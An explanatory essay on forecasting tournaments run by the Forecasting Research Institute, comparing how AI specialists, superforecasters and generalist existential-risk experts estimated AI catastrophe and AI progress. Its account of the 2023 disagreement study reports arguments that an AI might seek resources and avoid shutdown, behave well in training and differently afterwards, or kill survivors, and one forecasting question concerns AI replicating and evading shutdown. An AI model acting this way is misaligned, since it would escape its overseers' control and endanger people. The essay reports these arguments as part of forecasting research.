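# Are AI specialists or generalist existential-risk experts better at forecasting AI catastrophe?

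## Who forecast AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, and what did each group say?

Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Many researchers now include artificial intelligence (AI) because they worry that systems more capable than humans might pursue goals harmful to people, or might help someone kill on a huge scale. Estimates of how likely this is differ enormously. Some of the people who make them build AI systems, some study threats to humanity in general, and some have no background in either but a good record of predicting world events.

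In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put all of these people into one contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Ezra Karger, an economist who runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, described the tournament's origins in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his personal risk estimates in his book *The Precipice*, including a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. Many people cited the table, but it gave one person's view across several fields, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare it with.

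The tournament included AI specialists and two groups that could be called "generalists". General existential-risk experts study long-run dangers to humanity as a whole instead of a single hazard. Superforecasters have proved unusually accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and may never have thought about human extinction before signing up. A comparison of specialists with "generalists" can come out differently depending on which group is meant.

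### The participants and the four stages

FRI's sample of 169 people consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI recruited the experts by writing to university departments, companies' research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 selected were 32 AI specialists, 15 general existential-risk experts, 12 experts on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. They were volunteers, many with ties to the effective altruism movement, and FRI cautioned against treating them as representative of their fields.

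(Some of FRI's forum posts swap the two totals and give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The post on AI risk that Hadshar wrote with FRI has this slip. Its own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is only possible if there were 89.)

In FRI's reports, who counts as a "domain expert" depends on the question, so an AI specialist is a domain expert on AI but not on nuclear war.

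Participants forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe and of AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the world's population below 5,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the definitions took about six months to write and ran to about three pages per question, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. These precise definitions exclude some outcomes people fear, such as AI systems taking permanent control of the world but leaving most people alive.

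The contest ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. In the first, everyone forecast alone. In the second, FRI put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts. The third stage mixed the two groups, and in the fourth the teams looked at other teams' work and could revise their forecasts again. Each team also wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments, and FRI offered prizes for good ones. Because the two groups worked separately before they mixed, their views can be compared before and after they heard from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that hearing from the other group changed those views very little.

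A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) cited tournament dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the forecasts below were made before most people had used a capable chatbot.

### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median, the forecast with half the group above it and half below.

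| Group | Number of people | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 30 (29 on extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 in the sample | not given | not given |
| Other experts | 33, or 48 with the general experts | not given | 2% |

The first two rows come from Hadshar, who gives medians only for those groups. The 2% comes from Mandel's *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023), which cites FRI's full report and attributes the figure to "other-domain experts". Mandel counts 48 experts outside AI but doesn't say whether the 2% includes forecasts from the 15 general existential-risk experts. Neither source gives a separate median for those 15 or confidence intervals for the AI questions.

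The missing median is a problem because these 15 people are one of the two kinds of generalist in the comparison. Anyone can compute it from the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public package of code and anonymised data that includes the individual forecasts and each expert's specialty. The 15 answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 vary less than the other groups' answers, differing by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred, with no extreme outliers.

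Even if the median were known, it would be only a rough figure, because it would come from 15 people. Another comment on FRI's announcement compares the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause by 2100. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, and about five times the bottom for the general existential-risk experts. These intervals show uncertainty about each group's median, not how unsure each person felt.

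The AI forecasts in the table are often confused with the same tournament's forecasts of extinction from all causes by 2100, which were 6% for the median expert and 1% for the median superforecaster. For catastrophe from all causes, the medians were 20% and 9%. Karger, speaking from memory in the interview, gave 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction, but those are 3% and 0.38%.

The AI specialists put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at between five and six times the superforecasters' figure, and the risk of AI extinction at about eight times. The ratios are larger for nearer dates. For AI extinction by 2050, the specialists' median was 1.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.03%, a factor of 37. By 2030 the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a factor of 200. For AI catastrophe, they were 5% and 0.73% by 2050, and 0.35% and 0.01% by 2030. For later dates, the gap is larger in percentage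 points but smaller as a ratio, so I'd be wary of any summary that quotes only one of these measures.

Although the superforecasters gave AI low probabilities, they considered it a significant threat relative to others. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Hadshar also reports that both superforecasters and experts would give AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and of the time of 100 new researchers, even though the two groups' probabilities of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

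After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median was 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without the condition. Among 23 AI specialists it was 6%, up from 2%, so the specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI. (The medians without the condition are lower than those in the table because only some participants answered the follow-up.)

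Medians also hide how much people disagreed within each group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, examined 163 individual forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. After excluding the zeros and converting the rest to annual risks, Grilo found that the 95th-percentile forecast was about 489,000 times the 5th-percentile one. A few forecasters may have entered tiny numbers just to mean "no".

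Another reason to treat the exact figures with caution is that estimates of extinction risk can depend on how the question is asked. FRI separately surveyed members of the public and found that asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered their estimates by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee, replying to a comment on the announcement, guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

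### Why the outcome will barely separate the groups

Forecasting researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose that 2100 comes and AI has not caused extinction. The AI specialists' median of 3% earns 0.03² = 0.0009. The superforecasters' 0.38% earns 0.0038², or about 0.000014. The second score is some 60 times smaller, which sounds decisive, but both are very nearly perfect, and the ratio comes from squaring small numbers. (The forecasters who answered zero would beat everybody.)

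A better way to measure the evidence from the outcome is to compare the probabilities each group gave it. The specialists' median forecast gave survival a probability of 97%, and the superforecasters' gave it 99.62%. Survival therefore favours the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). Someone who began with even odds on which forecast was right would end up about 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 this way would take around 112 independent risks of the same kind, with none of them occurring.

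Extinction would favour the specialists' forecast by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to score it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are a little easier to test, because there could be survivors. A century without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.11, and a catastrophe would favour the specialists by a factor of 5.6. FRI can first check these forecasts in 2030, and if no AI catastrophe has occurred by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.003.

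The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to answer carefully. A participant who believed 3% but reported 0.38% would expect to lose only about 0.0007 on the Brier score, and wouldn't learn the result until 2100. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is so slow.

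### Reciprocal scoring

For questions with dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which replaces the unknown outcome with other participants' forecasts. Each participant gave a probability for the event and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. As soon as the tournament closed, FRI could compare those predictions with the groups' actual forecasts, and the closer they were, the higher the participant's score.

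A participant might think the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 5%, and predict median forecasts of 1% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. If the actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, the score depends on how far 1% is from 0.38% and 4% is from 3%. The participant's own 5% doesn't affect the score, so people can hold an unusual view without being penalized, provided they know it is unusual.

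Skill at predicting other participants' answers is only indirectly linked to accuracy. If the others are reasoning carefully from shared evidence, a good way to predict their answers is to work through that evidence oneself. But a participant can also do well by knowing the group's habits, and if the group shares a mistake, predicting that mistake earns a better score. Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well on this measure also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. Superforecasters scored higher than experts in the tournament, though their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers.

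## Why did the groups disagree, and why did debate not bring them together?

The superforecasters and AI specialists finished the 2022 tournament almost as far apart as they began. In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 were much more worried. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote both sides at length under aliases, and the quotations explain much of what is unclear from the tournament's medians.

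### The arguments for low and high estimates

Superforecasters in the tournament pointed to the long history of hype about AI. In the 2023 study, a sceptic called Blake compared the warnings to the Y2K scare, when many people feared that computer systems would fail at the start of 2000. The concerned participants accepted that many supposedly revolutionary technologies had mattered little, but replied that AI had recently progressed faster than predicted and that past cases are a poor guide to something that could change the world so radically. Several sceptics listed the speed of progress as one of the other side's best arguments.

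Superforecasters also doubted that making existing models larger would be enough. Gus, another sceptic, expected that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs to get from pattern matching to anything like independent agency. Others thought that useful training data might run out, or that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Ume, on the concerned side, agreed that more computing power alone would not be enough, but thought that cleverly combining it with existing methods would be. Concerned participants also expected AI that matched human researchers to speed up its own development, so the last stage of development could be short.

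The groups also disagreed about whether an AI would kill all but a few thousand people, given the difficulty of reaching the many who live in remote places. Blake pointed out that humans kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants answered that an AI able to kill most people would have reasons to kill the survivors too, because they could retaliate or might occupy resources it wanted. They added that it could kill survivors as a side effect of large building projects, even if it didn't care about them either way.

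Disagreement about whether anyone would survive explains some of the gap between the two groups, but most of the gap remains on a question that doesn't require everyone to die. FRI asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe (0.12% against 20%).

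More of the disagreement concerns what goals an AI would have. The sceptics argued that the range of possible goals is enormous, that few of them require getting rid of people, and that an AI trained on human writing might also pick up human values. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Stella, one of the concerned participants, also argued that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without having the motives behind it, and then act differently in a new situation. The median forecasts for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned, a factor of 600, while those for people using AI to cause extinction were 0.03% and 0.5%, a factor of about 17.

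Superforecasters expected governments and companies to respond as the dangers became visible. Specialists thought competition would hinder that response, since advanced AI would be worth a great deal to whichever company or country had it first. Teshi, another concerned participant, said that leading laboratories were already neglecting simple precautions.

Teshi also said the two sides calculated the risk differently. Sceptics tended to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants listed what must go right for humanity to survive. With invented numbers, for example, four necessary failures at 20% each give a 0.16% chance of extinction. Four necessary successes at 95% each give an 81% chance of survival, and so a 19% chance of extinction. None of these inputs seems extreme, yet the results are close to the two groups' actual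 medians. Both calculations are valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the dispute is over which list describes the situation.

### How much do timelines explain?

Superforecasters expected advanced AI not much later than specialists did, so timing alone does not explain why they were less worried. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected it by 2060 and the median specialist by 2046, and either date leaves decades before 2100. When FRI asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, the median forecasts for extinction were still 1% among superforecasters and 6% among specialists.

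The follow-up study had similar results. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. (Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".) Sceptics thought that AI might remain a tool, that machines would take longer to master physical tasks, or that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. Their median probability for that last possibility was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

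Forecasters in the tournament were more divided over economic growth. Superforecasters gave a 2–3% chance that the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year, and AI specialists gave 25%. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in five years, so this is close to a disagreement about whether AI will transform the world or just improve it. In the 2023 study, the median probability of such growth by 2070 was 2% among sceptics and 43% among concerned participants. The highest forecast from a sceptic (11.2%) was below the lowest forecast from a concerned participant (15%).

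The participants' conditional forecasts don't support the idea that the groups disagreed about risk because they disagreed about economic growth. Ten of the 22 said that growth above 15% would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others reasoned that if AI was producing that much wealth, people must have learned to control it.

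### Why the tournament changed so few minds

Some participants and readers blamed the tournament's design. Rosenberg and colleagues cite Damien Laird's post-mortem, which describes comments and messages declining over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months' discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for even a clever person to absorb the case for AI risk. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had forgotten that smart people thought otherwise. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The high dropout rate among experts probably also made the debate less effective.

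In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. This would help explain why four months of shared arguments did not move their forecasts, as careful updating should have done. Participants may have done this more freely on long-range questions because the answers would not be known soon. In support, the paper reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

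That evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The misjudgement of other people's views is stronger evidence, because it suggests that these participants overestimated how widely others shared their worry. But they could be wrong about that and still be right about AI. The pattern also concerns only the more worried side, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either.

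### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up study partly tested the complaint that participants had engaged too little. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, most of them moderated, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

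Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and several had strong forecasting records of their own. Two of the sceptics were domain experts. FRI also chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the study is useful for finding the reasons for disagreement but is weak evidence of what specialists or superforecasters think on average.

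Its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this small movement came partly from the news, since three of the six credited the public and political reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

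Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the disagreement: that the sides hadn't engaged with or understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that their worldviews differed well beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence that poor engagement between the groups does not explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's main arguments roughly as that group would have stated them. The groups were therefore not simply ignorant of each other's arguments, though a person can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it compelling. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them.

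### How FRI ranked the cruxes

The participants and FRI wanted to test whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap. They came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. FRI turned the best ideas into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the risk if it didn't.

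A shocking event makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, so FRI ranked questions by expected change of belief. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). D measures the distance between a new estimate *q* and an old one *p*, and is zero if they are the same. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in plain percentage points.

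Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer to this question would give her about 2% of the information she'd get from learning whether the catastrophe happens, which makes it a good crux by the study's standards.

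The table gives group medians for five of the questions. The last two columns show each group's estimate of existential risk if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk: yes / no | Concerned group's risk: yes / no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.78% |
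| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.67% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.39% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.89% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.75% |

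Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became worried, and the concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, became less worried. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change at all in response to the alignment researchers. FRI thinks participants assumed that something important must have happened if people whose reasoning they respected had changed their minds by 2030, and weren't planning to copy them.

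Some much-discussed topics, such as faster American economic growth and mandatory testing of AI models, had no value of information for the median person on either side.

Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes each and may not be robust. For example, one question asked about two escalating disasters caused by AI. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37% in the ten-minute version, but 17%, below their starting point, when participants spent about an hour on the question.

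### One crux worked through

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance of happening. In expectation, it therefore adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the sceptic's estimate.

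Such a finding would make some of the concerned participants more worried, because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. It would reassure others, because the tests had worked and governments had been warned.

FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and the pair in the middle on this question was Blake and Yael. Blake put the existential risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR made the finding, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they'd be further apart. If it didn't, Blake would be at 0.196% and Yael at 19.4%, which narrows the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (FRI's own figure is 21.48, apparently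 because it applied the 5.35% reduction from its logarithmic measure to the original gap.)

Even the best of the 250 ideas narrows the expected gap by only one point. Small numbers are likely because consistent forecasters can't expect new evidence to make them more or less worried on average. Their estimates should already include any change they expect. At Yael's own odds, the possible increase and decrease in Yael's estimate cancel out. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined probability of the finding is about 9 points lower than Yael's, and the finding makes an 11-point difference to Yael's estimate. Nine per cent of 11 points is about one point. A question could close much more of the gap only if the two people disagreed strongly about whether something would happen by 2030 and at least one of them thought the risk depended almost entirely on it.

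The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how likely they could think they were to change their minds substantially. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

Answering some questions would probably widen the disagreement. One such question was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, who was concerned and put the risk at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the gap would most likely widen.

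The conditions of one crux, a question about mathematics, appear to have been met. It covers the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof obtained with AI appeared in November 2026. The question formally resolves only when a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers rules that AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had thought such a result more likely than the concerned group did, and the medians in the table suggest it should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Most of the other questions run until 2030, so before then they can resolve only as "yes".

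### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when FRI asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
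| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The rows are separate medians, so they needn't add up. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability in this century because it expected AI to take over soon, which would settle whether things went well or badly. The sceptics spread theirs over a longer period. This supports the hypothesis about longer-run expectations and shows that the sceptics weren't complacent about AI. Gus remarked that they regarded even a 1% risk as high.

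Still, the 30% and 40% forecasts agree less than they seem to, because people can reach similar totals on the broader set of outcomes by worrying about different things. Misery is also much easier to imagine than extinction. For a large drop in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the other group's 2%. The forecasts on the broader set also run to the year 3023, and no one has shown skill at forecasting that far ahead.

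Rosenberg and colleagues also came to think that part of the dispute had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

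## Who has forecast AI progress better so far?

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about events only two or three years away. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and FRI published the scores in September 2025. On the AI questions, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, though both groups expected much less progress than there was.

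### Four questions about AI

Three of these questions asked how well language models would do on the standard tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

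| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance. If each outcome counts as a yes-or-no event, their average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both scores are worse than a forecaster would have gotten by always answering 50%.

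An earlier experiment had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The true scores fell at the far upper end of the range the forecasters had thought possible.

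The four results favour the specialists as forecasters of AI progress by somewhere between about 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer the lower figure. The upper figure comes from multiplying the four ratios, as if the questions were independent. Someone who started with even odds between the groups would then end up more than 98% confident in the specialists. But the questions aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models pushed up the results on all of them. The lower figure is a typical single ratio, which would be the right weight if the four were really one question asked four times. It would leave the same person about 74% confident.

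Even a ratio of 3 to 1 is much stronger evidence than the factor of 1.03 that a century without extinction would provide about the groups' extinction forecasts. But it is evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, which is different from skill at forecasting extinction. The specialists also tended to predict somewhat earlier dates for AI milestones in general, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A group that expects fast progress everywhere will seem accurate whenever progress is fast, even if it doesn't understand the particular tests.

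The tournament also asked about the cost of the largest AI training run. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' figure for current spending at $35 million and the experts' at $60 million, which matches an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI. The groups were closer on annual spending growth, with superforecasters expecting 6.4% to 11% and experts 5.7% to 19.5%, but Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, compared with less than two and a half at 34%.

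That comparison groups all the tournament's experts together, including the general existential-risk experts, so it can't show how the AI specialists did. FRI's summary of the scoring also doesn't include the actual cost of the largest run.

### Why the specialists' lead disappeared overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

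The experts' score combines each kind of expert's forecasts in their own field, including climate experts on climate and nuclear experts on nuclear weapons, so the tie was not between superforecasters and AI specialists alone. The climate experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

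Experts in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong than the superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in whatever they study, and this optimism may have happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Four related AI questions and two climate questions are too few to tell whether the experts had real insight into AI or were just optimistic.

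The choice of questions also kept the scores close together. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those, as with extinction, any low probability gets a nearly perfect score.

Simple rules did well for the same reason. FRI compared the participants with one algorithm that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. FRI attributes this partly to the unlikely events and partly to quantities that moved slowly or kept to their trends. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the benchmarks, so it is not a good way to forecast AI.

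The participants did have some skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

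FRI's summary doesn't give a separate score for the 15 general existential-risk experts, so their record on AI progress is missing from the comparison. Their median forecast for AI extinction was also missing.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk

Participants who had forecast the near future well were not consistently more or less worried about existential risk than the others. FRI divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100, because a view shared by the most accurate forecasters would deserve extra attention. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

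The accuracy scores behind that finding cover bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they may not reflect a particular talent for forecasting AI. They are also based on 38 questions, many of them easy for everyone, which makes them a noisy measure of a person's skill, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero.

Even a perfect record of forecasting AI benchmarks might be weak evidence about whose long-run forecasts to believe. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later. But people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch contrasts the researchers Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between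 them is how much they think benchmark scores indicate about progress towards human-level AI.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and includes some broader tests of AI progress. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

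### A newer panel

FRI started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts about AI every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whom FRI compares with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament.

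LEAP's experts are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists, so comparing the two studies directly can mislead. An economist who studies AI's effect on wages counts as an expert in LEAP, but might not have counted as an AI specialist in the 2022 tournament.

In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts on 69% of the questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters expected more progress in drug discovery, forecasting that AI-discovered drugs would bring in 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

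The public usually expected less progress than either group. Forecasts differed little between the kinds of expert but a lot between individual experts. About half the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had moved closer to the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, panellists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a 10-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved in nine months.

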